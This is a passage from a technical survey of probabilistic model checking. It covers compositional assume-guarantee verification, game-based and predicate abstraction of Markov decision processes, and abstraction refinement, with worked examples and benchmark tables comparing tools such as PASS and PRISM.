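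The projected scheduler can be more complicated than the original. In an example from *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, the original scheduler's choices depend only on the current state. In one local state, its projection takes an action with probability 0.1 after one history and probability 1 after another, because the history carries information about the other component. A projected scheduler may also stop, since the component may never move again in the full system.

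Stopping can't violate a safety property, but it can prevent something that should eventually happen. When Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues extend the rule to such properties and to expected costs in *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (2013), they therefore require fair schedulers, which let every component take infinitely many steps.

In one of their examples, a machine does two jobs. A slow job takes 3 seconds. A fast job takes 1 second but fails with probability 0.1 and has to be repeated, so it takes 10/9 seconds on average. If the controller requests at most 0.5 slow jobs on average and never switches the machine off, the expected total time is at most 2 · 10/9 + 0.5 · (3 − 10/9) = 19/6 seconds.

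A bound that ignores the independence of components can be much weaker than necessary. Suppose ten processes flip one fair coin each. A bound on any single coin shows only that the probability of at least one head is 1/2 or more, whereas multiplying the probabilities of tails gives 1 − 1/2¹⁰, about 0.999. Under a rule from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, if two components share no actions and avoid failure with probabilities of at least g₁ and g₂, at least one of them avoids it with probability at least 1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂).

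Without assumptions this is correct, because nothing that happens in one component can raise the other's risk above its worst case. But the published rule also allows an assumption about each component, and in that form it is wrong. Suppose a scheduler chooses whether each of two components succeeds or fails, and assume that each succeeds with probability at least 0.8. The rule gives a probability of at least 0.96 that at least one succeeds. But the scheduler can make the first component fail with probability 0.2 and then choose the same result for the second. Both assumptions hold, but at least one component succeeds with probability only 0.8, because both fail together with probability 0.2. The proof multiplies the two projected probabilities as if the scheduler's choices in the components were independent.

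### What separate checking achieved

The consensus experiments in the same work seem unaffected, since they apply this rule to coin protocols that meet their bounds without assumptions. The other case study is Zeroconf, a protocol with which a new device picks an unused network address. The probabilities in the table are worst-case probabilities of error:

| Model | States of the product | PRISM | Separate checking | Exact error | Proved bound |
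|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 3 rounds | 1,418,545 | 18,971 s | 30 s | 0.229092 | 0.229092 |
| Consensus, 4 rounds | 150,487,585 | 78,955 s | 376 s | 0.052483 | 0.052483 |
| Consensus, 4 rounds, larger coin protocol | 2,028,200,209 | out of memory | 472 s | – | 0.000623 |
| Zeroconf, 2 probes | 91,041 | 39 s | 9 s | 2.0 · 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 · 10⁻⁴ |
| Zeroconf, 8 probes | 1,892,952 | 592 s | 108 s | 9.5 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 · 10⁻⁶ |
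| Zeroconf, 4 probes and a deadline | 2,288,771 | 128 s | 431 s | 7.0 · 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 · 10⁻⁴ |

The larger coin protocol makes the product 13 times larger, but the linear program still has 141,168 variables because an assumption replaces the protocol. For consensus, the bounds are exact wherever PRISM could confirm them. For Zeroconf with eight probes, the bound is correct but about 9,500 times too high, so it can't be used to show that the error is below one in a million.

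Checking components separately was slower than PRISM in the case with a deadline. Kwiatkowska and colleagues identify the linear program as the main limit on the size of system they can handle. The extended version of their paper mentions a later method for multi-objective questions that uses value iteration, which has a worse theoretical bound but tends to be faster.

### Where the assumptions come from

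In these experiments, people supplied the assumptions. This takes insight into the system, because an assumption has to be true of the first component, much simpler than it, and strong enough to prove the guarantee.

Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker automate this step in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning* by adapting L*, an algorithm that builds a finite automaton from answers to queries about which sequences it should accept. But *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012) points out that earlier learning methods either relied on an incomplete rule or might never finish. With an incomplete rule, a property can be true even though no assumption of the permitted kind proves it.

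Using a small probabilistic model as the assumption, instead of a formula, avoids incompleteness. The checker must then show that this model can reproduce everything the first component does. A suitable assumption always exists for a true property, because the component itself can serve as one, but it helps only if it is much smaller than the component. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite work on finding such models by starting with a coarse one and refining it.

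### Components with uncertain probabilities

Engineers often know a failure rate only approximately. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (March 2026) extends the assume-guarantee rules to parallel components with uncertain probabilities. In one version, the probabilities are polynomials in unknown parameters, and the rules cover all permitted parameter values at once. Another rule makes it possible to tell from the components alone whether a result for the whole system rises or falls with a parameter.

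In the other version, the environment picks a distribution from a permitted set at every step. The rules remain valid if these sets are convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their members, and the environment's choices may depend on the past. The rules don't automatically apply to environments without memory.

They also fail under a common shortcut that multiplies the endpoints of probability intervals. Suppose two components each flip a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The shortcut gives each of the four joint results an interval from 0.16 to 0.36. These intervals allow probabilities of 0.36 for two heads, 0.32 for heads then tails, and 0.16 for each of the other two results. The first coin would then land heads with probability 0.68, although its own model allows at most 0.6, so a bound proved for that component alone would be false in the combined model.

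The work is theoretical. It builds on the case studies of Kwiatkowska and colleagues as evidence that such rules are practical.

### Models composed in sequence

Some recent compositional methods are designed for sequential rather than concurrent systems. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt et al., 2024) considers MDPs whose parts run one after another, possibly in loops. Its typical example is a robot moving through a building. Each room is a small MDP with entrances and exits, and a string diagram specifies which exits lead to which entrances.

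The robot is in only one room at a time, so the total number of states is the sum of the rooms' state counts. If two robots moved at once, each joint state would be a pair of positions, and the diagram of rooms would not break up those pairs. The method therefore doesn't address state explosion from parallel composition, although it uses the same multi-objective techniques as the assume-guarantee rules.

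The difficulty is that the best behaviour in one room depends on what lies beyond its exits. In one example, a scheduler reaches the first exit with probability 0.2 and the second with 0.4, while another reaches them with 0.3 and 0.1. If the chances of success after the exits are v₁ and v₂, the second scheduler is better exactly when v₁ > 3v₂. Analysing the room alone can't determine whether this holds.

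The tool therefore computes the room's Pareto curve, which contains all combinations of exit probabilities in which no scheduler can raise one without lowering another. It replaces the room with a small MDP that leads straight from the entrances to the exits and has one action for each corner of the curve. It then connects these small MDPs and solves the result. Since exact curves can have too many corners, it approximates each curve from below and above, which gives guaranteed bounds on the final answer.

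On a grid of 100 by 100 rooms with one-way doors, the whole MDP has 110 million states and does not fit in 16 gigabytes of memory. The tool solved it in 32 seconds, because the grid contains only 14 different rooms and the tool analysed each once. With two-way doors and smaller rooms, the tool timed out after 15 minutes on a model with 850,000 states, which ordinary model checking solved in 19 seconds. Watanabe and colleagues attribute the timeout to rooms with more than three exits, whose curves have too many dimensions.

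Loops can magnify errors. For example, if a robot goes from a room to the goal with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009, and back to the room's entrance with probability 0.99, it eventually reaches the goal with a probability between 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1 and 0.009/(1 − 0.99) = 0.9. The loop has increased the uncertainty from 0.008 to 0.8. In the experiments with the finer approximation, however, the final error stayed below 0.0008.

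*Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) addresses the qualitative question of whether a scheduler for the same kind of sequential model can visit certain states infinitely often with probability 1. The method needs no Pareto curves. For each entrance, it records which exits a strategy may use and whether the strategy has a positive chance of visiting one of those states on the way.

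## How abstraction bounds a probability with fewer states

Abstraction merges states even if they are not bisimilar, and computes an interval that contains the true probability.

Suppose three components fail with probabilities 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 in each step and never recover. An engineer wants the probability that all three have failed after two steps. An abstraction could record only how many components still work, which gives four cases instead of eight states. The first step starts with all three working, so its results have exact probabilities. What happens in the second step depends on which components are left:

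| Still working after step 1 | Probability | Chance that the rest fail in step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5119 | 0.0080 |
| 2 | 0.3841 | 0.0380 to 0.0420 |
| 1 | 0.0960 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.0080 | 1 |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives a probability between 0.0449 and 0.0484. The exact answer is 0.0465. With failure rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 instead, the range widens to between 0.026 and 0.061, around an exact answer of 0.035, because the merged states now differ more.

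### Blocks and the abstract MDP

A partition divides the states into blocks, so that every state belongs to exactly one block. Target states may not share a block with other states. A distribution μ over states then becomes a distribution over blocks by simple addition:

μ̄(B) = Σ μ(s) over all states s in B

The abstract MDP has one state for each block. That state has all the actions of the block's members, with their probabilities added up in this way.

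Any scheduler of the original system has a counterpart in the abstract MDP that gives the same probabilities, because each block has every choice available in its member states. The abstract maximum is therefore an upper bound on the true maximum, and the abstract minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum.

The abstract MDP gives a poor lower bound on the maximum probability and a poor upper bound on the minimum. Suppose state s1 has two actions that reach the goal with probability 0.9 and 0.5, and s2 has two that reach it with probability 0.7 and 0.2. If the chosen action does not reach the goal, the run can never reach it. The true maximum is 0.9 from s1 and 0.7 from s2, and the true minimum is 0.5 from s1 and 0.2 from s2. A block that contains both states has all four actions, so the abstract MDP only places each of these maxima and minima between 0.2 and 0.9.

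The upper bound of 0.9 on the maximum is useful, but the lower bound of 0.2 isn't, and no analysis of the abstract MDP could improve it. Four states with a single action each, reaching the goal with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, would merge into the same abstract MDP, and the maximum for the last of them is 0.2. The abstract MDP no longer records which actions belong to the same state, so it mixes the system's choices with uncertainty about which state the system is in.

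If the goal is an error and the requirement is "at most 0.95", the upper bound is enough to prove it. If the requirement is "at most 0.6", both states violate it, but the abstract MDP cannot show this. Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, in *Probabilistic CEGAR*, refute such requirements by looking for a set of abstract paths that the real system can also follow and whose total probability is above the threshold. Checking each path separately isn't enough, because two paths may be possible only from different initial states, and then their probabilities can't be added.

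This problem does not arise for Markov chains, because every choice in the abstract MDP is then about which state of the block the system is in, so both bounds are useful. For this reason, *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) describes RAPTURE, an early tool that used abstract MDPs, as more suitable for Markov chains.

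### Two players instead of one

In 2006 Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, separated the two kinds of choice by giving them to different players. Each round of the game has three parts:

1. Player 1 picks a state from the current block.
2. Player 2 picks one of the actions available in that state.
3. Chance determines the next block.

Player 2 takes the part of the scheduler, and player 1 stands for the information that merging has removed. Depending on whether each player tries to raise or lower the probability of reaching the goal, the game has four values. For the block with s1 and s2 they are:

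| Bound | Player 1 | Player 2 | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, upper | raises | raises | max(0.9, 0.7) | 0.9 |
| Maximum, lower | lowers | raises | min(0.9, 0.7) | 0.7 |
| Minimum, upper | raises | lowers | max(0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| Minimum, lower | lowers | lowers | min(0.5, 0.2) | 0.2 |

The maximum therefore lies in [0.7, 0.9] and the minimum in [0.2, 0.5]. The lower bound of 0.7 also shows, without a search for paths, that the system violates the requirement "at most 0.6".

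For larger models, value iteration works as before, with one number per block and an extra minimum or maximum for player 1. The lower bound on the maximum, for example, satisfies

x(B) = minₛ maxₐ Σ P(s, a, C) · x(C)

where s ranges over the states in B, a over the actions available in s, and C over all blocks. P(s, a, C) is the probability that a leads from s into C.

The interval is valid because the system is always in some state of the current block, and player 1 may pick that state. The interval can be wider than necessary because player 1 may also pick another state in the block. In the example with three components, player 1 can assume that the two least reliable components are left whenever two are left, although this is true in only 31 percent of those cases.

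Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a small MDP in which the true minimum probability is 0.789 and the true maximum is 0.947. Their game bounds the minimum within [0.7, 0.889] and the maximum within [0.889, 1], while the abstract MDP bounds both within [0.7, 1]. Kattenbelt and colleagues later proved that splitting blocks never makes the bounds worse. When every state has its own block, the bounds are exact.

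Player 1 can still pick individual states in the game, but states whose actions give the same set of distributions over blocks count as a single choice. A program therefore has to store only the blocks, the distinct distributions and how they are grouped, rather than every individual state.

### Eight hosts and 881 blocks

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the method on Zeroconf, the protocol described in the previous section for choosing a network address. A new host picks one of M addresses at random and sends four probes to check whether another host already uses it. The model has 2N + 1 components, which are the new host and two channels for each of the N other hosts.

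They chose the partition by hand. It replaces the M addresses with two cases, fresh and already in use. It also replaces the separate states of the channels with the number of hosts that haven't yet received the current message, the time since it was sent and the kind of address it contains. With 64 addresses, the sizes are:

| Other hosts | States | Transitions | Blocks | Transitions between blocks |
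|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50,377 | 98,080 | 737 | 1,594 |
| 6 | 282,185 | 839,824 | 833 | 1,762 |
| 8 | 838,905 | 2,439,600 | 881 | 1,850 |

Each additional host adds at most 48 blocks, and additional addresses add none. For eight hosts, the bounds on the expected time are tight:

| Quantity | Lower bound | Exact | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum expected time | 8.109 s | 8.145 s | 8.219 s |
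| Maximum expected time | 8.123 s | 8.225 s | 8.305 s |
| Maximum probability of ending up with a used address | 1.6 · 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 · 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 · 10⁻⁵ |

The last row comes from their results for the opposite event, success, whose probability they bound between 0.99993776 and 0.99999984. This interval is narrow for the success probability but wide for the error probability relative to its size. The upper bound on the error probability is about five times too high and the lower bound about eighty times too low, so an engineer who cares about rare errors would need a finer partition.

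In the experiment, PRISM built the full product MDP before a separate program merged its states. The 2010 version by Kattenbelt and colleagues, which finds the partition automatically, also works this way. Both implementations shrink the numerical problem, since they don't need a value for every product state, but they still have to list those states and build the transitions first. Kwiatkowska and colleagues could therefore try only models that PRISM could build, and they named working directly from the model's text as a future goal.

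Magnifying-lens abstraction, which de Alfaro and Roy introduced in 2007, also needs the full MDP. As Kattenbelt and colleagues describe it, the method stores two bounds per block and computes them by running value iteration on the individual states of one block at a time. It must therefore store values for all the blocks and for the states of the largest one. With S states, storage is smallest with about √S blocks of √S states each, so the number of stored values is at least on the order of √S. On a Zeroconf model with 26,121 states, the method used 131 blocks, the largest with 1,005 states, while the game needed 699 blocks for the same precision.

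### Deriving the blocks from the commands

Predicate abstraction constructs the abstract model from the guarded commands, without building the product first. A predicate is a statement about the variables that is true or false in each state, such as "process 1 is waiting". States with the same truth value for every predicate form a block, so n predicates give at most 2ⁿ blocks.

In 2007 Wachter, Zhang and Hermanns, in *Probabilistic Model Checking Modulo Theories*, presented the first practical version for probabilistic programs, a tool named PASS. They explain it with a loop that has a single command:

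```
not bad and i < N  ->  0.9: i' = i + 1  +  0.1: bad' = (i = N - 1)
```

Initially i is 0 and bad is false. The loop advances with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, it sets bad to true if i has reached N − 1 and changes nothing if i has not. N can be any integer above 2, so there are infinitely many states. The predicates are i < N − 1, i = N − 1 and bad.

An SMT solver finds the abstract transitions. The tool gives it a formula that requires the guard to hold and uses Boolean variables to record which predicates are true before the step and after each possible result. Every solution in these Boolean variables is one abstract transition. The tool then excludes that solution and calls the solver again, until there are none left. The loop has three:

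| Block before | After the 0.9 result | After the 0.1 result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| i < N − 1, not bad | i < N − 1, not bad | i < N − 1, not bad | N = 3, i = 0 |
| i < N − 1, not bad | i = N − 1, not bad | i < N − 1, not bad | N = 3, i = 1 |
| i = N − 1, not bad | i ≥ N, not bad | i = N − 1, bad | N = 3, i = 2 |

The maximum probability of reaching a block where bad is true is 0.1. This is the exact answer for every N above 2, and finding it took four solver calls.

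In the worst case, a command with k possible results and n predicates has 2^((k+1)n) solutions, which is 512 for the loop and enormous for realistic numbers of predicates. The actual number is usually much smaller, and Wachter and colleagues reduce it further by splitting a command into independent parts when its assignments affect unrelated predicates. For one model with 61 predicates, splitting cut the time from 45 seconds to 1.2 seconds.

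The main case study is a protocol that sends a file in chunks over unreliable channels and limits the number of retries. In a single run, the tool proved that the probability of the receiver getting no part of the file is at most 8 · 10⁻⁶, for files of any length and any limit of at least two retries. Extracting the abstract model took a quarter of a second, but PRISM then took over three minutes to build its transition matrix, so even an abstract model can be slow to build.

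For concurrent programs, PASS first joins all components into one. This multiplies the commands for shared actions, so ten components with two commands each for the same action produce 1,024 joint commands. The tool doesn't otherwise compose the components, never lists the product's states, and needs values only for blocks of states. But it builds an abstract MDP, so it provides only an upper bound on the maximum probability. The paper *PASS*, by Hahn, Hermanns and colleagues, describes a later version that also refines its abstractions.

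### The price of the second bound

Building the game requires more information from the commands than building the abstract MDP, for which PASS can treat each command separately. To determine player 1's options, a tool must find which commands can be available together in a single state. In *Game-Based Probabilistic Predicate Abstraction in PRISM*, Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) call such a combination an overlap and use an SMT solver to list all of them.

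In the lock example with two processes, the maximum probability that process 1 holds the lock within three steps, starting with all processes idle, was 0.36. Three predicates are enough for any number of processes: process 1 is idle, process 1 is waiting, and another process is critical. They give five reachable blocks.

Both bounds on the maximum are then exactly 0.36. Whenever process 1 is idle, or is waiting while the lock is free, it can make the same move from every state of the block. Player 2 can therefore choose that move whichever state player 1 picks, and no other move gives a better chance before the deadline.

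With 20 processes, the solver has to find 271 solutions if the 60 commands are treated separately. But every reachable state of the lock enables a different combination of commands, because the combination determines which process is critical and which ones are idle. A tool that lists these combinations for the whole system would therefore go through all 11.5 million reachable states to build a game with only five blocks.

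Kattenbelt and colleagues ran into this problem with a protocol in which 20 processes pass tokens around a ring. These are some of their results, using the faster of their two ways of deriving the game:

| Model | States | Blocks | Deriving the game | Solving the game | Full check in PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, 10 data frames | 987,136 | 964 | 126 s | 0.4 s | 153 s |
| Sliding window, 20 data frames | – | 2,074 | 334 s | 3.5 s | – |
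| Zeroconf, 8 hosts | 838,905 | 1,581 | 785 s | 209 s | 1,400 s |
| Token ring, 20 processes | 1,048,575 | 627 | 1,090,000 s | 0.02 s | 8.5 s |

The ring has one command per process, and the solver had to consider every state. Deriving the game took almost 13 days, while PRISM checked the full model in under nine seconds. The blocks were well chosen. There are exactly 627 ways to write 20 as a sum of positive whole numbers, which suggests that each block records the distances between neighbouring tokens but not their order.

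Abstraction succeeds most clearly on the sliding window protocol, which transmits numbered data frames. The abstraction leaves out the frames' contents, and each additional frame adds exactly 111 blocks. Kattenbelt and colleagues report no results for the full model with 12 or more frames, but they could still derive and solve the game.

Zeroconf has more blocks here than the 881 in the earlier experiment, although the predicates describe the same partition. One likely reason is that the solver also considers states the system can never reach. The tool explores only blocks reachable in the abstract model, but it does not check whether the individual states in those blocks are reachable. Kattenbelt and colleagues found that exploring only reachable blocks was essential for keeping the number of overlaps manageable.

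Deriving a game for each component separately and then combining the games can reduce the number of overlaps. This cut the time for Zeroconf from 6,370 seconds to 785. For the sliding window protocol with 20 frames, it increased the time from 334 seconds to 1,201, because each half of the protocol, taken alone, has to allow for any message the other half might send. The token ring could not be split this way, because each predicate refers to all the processes.

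Separate treatment can also loosen the bounds. Kattenbelt and colleagues give the example of a counter that moves up or down at random between 0 and 4, and an observer that records whether the counter differs from 2. If the predicates distinguish only 0, 4 and the values in between, the counter in the combined game can behave as if it were at 2 while the observer behaves as if the counter were at 1 or 3. Adding the predicate "the counter is at 2" rules this out.

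### Clocks and unbounded quantities

Some systems have infinitely many states regardless of how many components they have, so states must be merged before a checker can build anything. For example, the clocks in a probabilistic timed automaton can take any non-negative real value. *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement* (Bryce, Musliner and colleagues, 2026) describes game-based abstraction as the state of the art for these models. Each block of merged states consists of a control location and a region of clock values, and is called a "symbolic state" in that field.

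Abstraction can lose precision when an action has two random results. Suppose that after one result the system reaches the target only if the action came immediately, and after the other only if it came one time unit later. No single time for the action works for both results. If the abstraction's regions are too coarse, however, the game allows a different delay for each result, and its upper bound on the probability of reaching the target is 1.

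Expected values that grow without limit are another difficulty, because a single pair of numbers can't describe a block in which they differ endlessly. Barsotti and Wolovick (2010), in *Automatic Probabilistic Program Verification through Random Variable Abstraction*, give each block a linear expression instead. In one example, a program flips a fair coin until it lands heads and counts the flips in i. Two blocks, "finished" and "still flipping", have the expressions i and b₁ · i + b₀. Each round of iteration updates the coefficients:

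b₁ becomes (1 + b₁)/2, and b₀ becomes (1 + b₀ + b₁)/2

They converge to b₁ = 1 and b₀ = 2, so the expected final count is i + 2 from any unfinished state. Two blocks are enough to represent infinitely many values because the values within each block lie on a straight line.

### How many blocks a property needs

A few blocks are enough when the states in each block have nearly the same chances of reaching the target. The number of components matters less than how much the rest of the system affects the answer. In the lock, the other 19 processes affect process 1 only through whether one of them is in its critical section. In Zeroconf, the other hosts affect the answer mainly through how many of them still have to receive a message.

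A property may mention only one component and still depend on all of them. In the tree of machines from the section on separate transition relations, for example, an abstraction that ignored the lower levels would give a very wide interval for the probability that the root fails.

Two properties of the file transfer protocol differ in the same way. Wachter and colleagues could bound, for all file lengths at once, the probability that the receiver gets nothing. But the probability that the sender fails to report success rises with each additional chunk, so the only valid upper bound for a file of unspecified length was 1. Exact bounds for files of 16, 32 and 64 chunks required 60, 76 and 108 predicates, one more for each additional chunk.

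Properties that depend on every component individually are the hardest. Suppose 20 components have failure rates 0.10, 0.11 and so on up to 0.29, and the question is whether all of them fail by a deadline. An abstraction can sort them into groups with similar rates and count the working components in each group:

| Groups | Blocks | Largest difference in rates within a group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.19 |
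| 2 | 121 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0 |

Coarse groups of states can give bounds too wide to be useful for small probabilities. Suppose ten components each fail with probability 0.1 per step, and ten others with probability 0.3. If a group contains every state in which exactly ten components still work, the probability that those ten all fail in the next step ranges from 10⁻¹⁰ to 5.9 · 10⁻⁶, depending on which ten they are.

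The abstract model is still large even with the coarsest partition in the table. That partition has only 21 blocks, but each of the 1,048,576 states has a different distribution over them, and the abstraction contains all of these distributions. A tool could instead store a range of probabilities for each block, but the bounds would be wider. In 2010, Kattenbelt and colleagues knew of methods that did this for Markov chains, but didn't know of any demonstration that they worked in practice.

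## How refinement decides what to distinguish, and how it compares

Most of the good partitions in the previous section came from people who already understood the protocol. Abstraction refinement looks for a partition automatically. It starts with a few large blocks and splits them where the bounds are too wide to answer the question.

### The loop

A refinement tool repeats four steps:

1. It builds the abstract model for the current partition.
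2. It solves this model, which gives a lower and an upper bound for the initial state.
3. It stops if the interval is narrow enough, or if it already settles the requirement.
4. Otherwise it picks a block that makes the interval wide and splits it.

In the previous section, the states s1 and s2 shared a block whose maximum probability was between 0.7 and 0.9. If the system starts in a state s0 that leads to each of them with probability 0.5, s0 has the same interval, [0.7, 0.9], as long as they share a block. Player 1 picks s2 for the lower bound and s1 for the upper bound, so the two solutions differ in the choice made at this block. Once the tool separates the states, s1 has exactly 0.9 and s2 exactly 0.7, and the answer for s0 is 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.8.

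The tool may not need this split, because it can prove "at most 0.95" and refute "at most 0.6" using the unsplit block. It has to split the block only when the threshold is at least 0.7 and below 0.9.

Blocks that can't affect the answer may stay coarse even when the user wants an exact number. Suppose a scheduler sets a counter to either 2 or 1,000, and the goal is to reach 0. Each step lowers the counter by one with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends the run in failure.

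| Blocks for the counter | Bounds on the maximum probability |
|---|---|
| 0; 1 or more | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0; 1; 2 or more | 0 to 0.16 |
| 0; 1; 2; 3 or more | exactly 0.16 |

The last block in the third row still has a wide interval, from 0 to 0.064. But starting at 2 gives 0.16, so no value in that block can be a better choice, and the tool stops without distinguishing between the 998 values from 3 to 1,000.

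Hahn and colleagues describe how PASS uses an SMT solver to derive the abstract model from the commands. PASS stores the result in BDDs and uses them to remove blocks that the initial state can't reach or that can't reach the goal. It then converts the BDDs to a sparse matrix and runs value iteration on the matrix. Each round needs a new solution, so PASS updates the blocks backwards from the goal to reduce the number of iterations.

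### From one path to a set of paths

Refinement was already well established for systems without probabilities, where it is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). If the abstract model contains a path to an error, the tool checks whether the real system can follow it. If it can, the error is real. If it can't, the path is spurious, and the tool uses the reason for the failure to decide what to distinguish.

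In the counter example, suppose the requirement is "the counter reaches 0 with probability at most 0.3". The coarsest abstraction allows a probability of 0.4, because it includes a path from the start to "1 or more" and then straight to 0. The real counter is at 2 or 1,000 after leaving the start, so it can't reach 0 in one more step. The tool uses a technique called interpolation to look for a condition that follows from the first part of the path and contradicts the rest, such as "the counter is at least 2". Adding this predicate lowers the upper bound to 0.16, which proves the requirement.

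One path was enough to exceed the threshold in that example, which is unusual. If a program flips a coin until it lands heads and then fails, it violates the requirement "fails with probability at most 0.99". But its most likely path has probability 0.5, and only the seven most likely paths together exceed 0.99.

Hermanns and colleagues therefore define a counterexample as an abstract initial state together with a scheduler under which the probability of error exceeds the threshold. The state and scheduler determine a Markov chain, usually with cycles, so there may be infinitely many paths to examine. The tool checks each path with an SMT solver, in order of decreasing probability.

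Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the abstract scheduler reaches the error with probability 0.5:

| Path | Probability | Can the system follow it? | Confirmed so far | Not yet examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | yes | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.15 | no | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.08 | no | 0.20 | 0.07 |

After B, the remaining paths could still raise the total to 0.35, so the tool must continue. After C, they could raise it only to 0.27, which is below 0.3, so the whole counterexample is spurious. If the confirmed total had passed 0.3, the tool would have refuted the requirement and stopped.

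The probabilities of paths can be added only if the system can follow them all from the same initial state. The tool therefore solves an optimisation problem to find the initial state whose permitted paths have the largest total probability. If every path is possible but no single initial state permits enough of them, the tool splits the block of initial states. Hermanns and colleagues call this a heuristic choice because the same counterexample may remain after the split.

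Examining paths can take long, so the user sets a number of spurious paths after which the tool refines anyway.

Chadha and Viswanathan also worked on this problem in 2008, in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*. They too saw the main obstacles as defining, generating and checking counterexamples. They wrote that nobody had yet applied CEGAR to probabilistic systems, though Hermanns and colleagues cite work from 2005 that applied it to finite probabilistic games.

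### Refining without counterexamples

The oldest of these methods does not use counterexamples. D'Argenio, Jeannet and colleagues published it in 2001, and RAPTURE, the early tool from the previous section, implements it. If the abstract model can't show whether the requirement holds, the method makes the partition finer and tries again. This is worthwhile when splitting blocks takes much less computation than solving equations.

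The method in de Alfaro and Roy's *Magnifying-Lens Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* doesn't need counterexamples either. In the block with s1 and s2, it would go through the individual states, find the values 0.9 and 0.7, and use them as the block's bounds. It splits a block into smaller ones if the bounds stay far apart.

Hahn and colleagues point out that RAPTURE and magnifying-lens abstraction only work on finite models, because they unfold parts of the original state space. Both methods avoid a full value vector but still read the product's states. Roy, Parker and colleagues combine the magnifying lens with symbolic techniques in *Symbolic Magnifying Lens Abstraction in Markov Decision Processes*. The symbolic techniques can keep the product's transitions in compressed form, while the lens limits the number of values.

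### Splitting where the players' choices differ

A tool can find the block to split by comparing two solutions of the game from the previous section. Kattenbelt and colleagues take this approach in their 2010 framework, and PRISM uses it for models with clocks.

The lock with two processes needs one such split. The question is again the maximum probability that process 1 holds the lock within three steps, starting with both processes idle. Suppose the tool starts with the guards of process 1 as predicates. These divide the states into four blocks, in which process 1 is idle, waiting and allowed to enter, waiting and not allowed to enter, or critical.

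The first interval is [0.1, 0.36]. For the lower bound, player 1 picks a state in which process 2 is critical. Process 1 must then ask for the lock (probability 0.2), process 2 must release it (0.5), and process 1 must enter. This takes all three steps and has probability 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1. For the upper bound, player 1 picks a state in which process 2 is not critical. The two choices differ only in process 2, so the tool splits the idle block by whether process 2 is critical, and both bounds become 0.36.

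The model's text already contains the missing predicate. Process 1 may enter its critical section only if no other process is critical, and its step from idle to waiting doesn't change the other processes. So the same condition must hold before that step. With 20 processes, this reasoning gives the single predicate "another process is critical" and the five blocks from the previous section.

Building the game took the most computation there, because the solver had to list every combination of commands that can be available together. Hahn and colleagues avoid this with parallel abstraction, a coarser game that reverses the order of moves, so the scheduler picks a command before the other player picks a state from the block. The tool can then abstract each command separately, which takes about 271 solver solutions instead of 11.5 million for the lock with 20 processes. Both bounds are still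 0.36, because moving process 1 is the best choice in every state that matters.

In other models, parallel abstraction gives looser bounds. Suppose command a reaches the goal with probability 0.9 from s1 and 0.2 from s2, and command b with 0.5 from s1 and 0.7 from s2. The original game gives a lower bound of 0.7 on the maximum probability. In parallel abstraction, the scheduler must choose a command before the state is known, so a guarantees only 0.2 and b only 0.5, and the lower bound drops to 0.5. More splits can tighten the bound, but they require more refinement rounds.

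In another variant, Katoen and Sher refine the states of the two players separately, with one refinement loop inside another. *Towards Abstraction-based Probabilistic Program Analysis* adopts improvements from the verification of ordinary software. It builds on the game because the distance between the two bounds measures how precise the current abstraction is.

### PASS against PRISM on the same models

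The direct evidence that refinement can outperform checking the whole model comes mainly from Hermanns and colleagues, who compared PASS with PRISM 3.1.1 on a computer with 1.5 gigabytes of memory. Each run could take up to two hours. In the wireless network model, they examined the probability that a station's back-off counter reaches a given value. This counter rises after collisions and makes the station wait longer.

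| Model and question | States in PRISM | Abstract states | Rounds | PRISM | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless network, limit 5, counter reaches 3 | 5,195,000 | 34,000 | 9 | 93 s | 72 s |
| Wireless network, limit 6, counter reaches 3 | 12,616,000 | 34,000 | 9 | 302 s | 88 s |
| Wireless network, limit 6, counter reaches 6 | 12,616,000 | – | 9 | 2,024 s | 306 s |
| The same with longer transmissions | – | – | 9 | over 2 hours | 311 s |
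| CSMA/CD, limit 3, both stations deliver | 41,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 10 s | 9 s |
| CSMA/CD, limit 4, both stations deliver | 124,000 | 6,000 | 14 | 56 s | 38 s |
| CSMA/CD, limit 3, delivery before a back-off | 41,000 | 500 | 12 | 10 s | 10 s |
| CSMA/CD, limit 4, delivery before a back-off | 124,000 | 500 | 12 | 21 s | 11 s |
| File transfer, 16 chunks, no success reported | 2,000 | 2,000 | 9 | 5.4 s | 9 s |
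| File transfer, 32 chunks, no success reported | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9 | 12 s | 21 s |
| File transfer, 64 chunks, no success reported | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8 | 26 s | 91 s |

Hermanns and colleagues print 771,000 abstract states for the two rows that have no number here. This is probably a misprint, because they list only 113,000 transitions for the same abstraction, and every reachable state except an initial one needs at least one transition leading into it.

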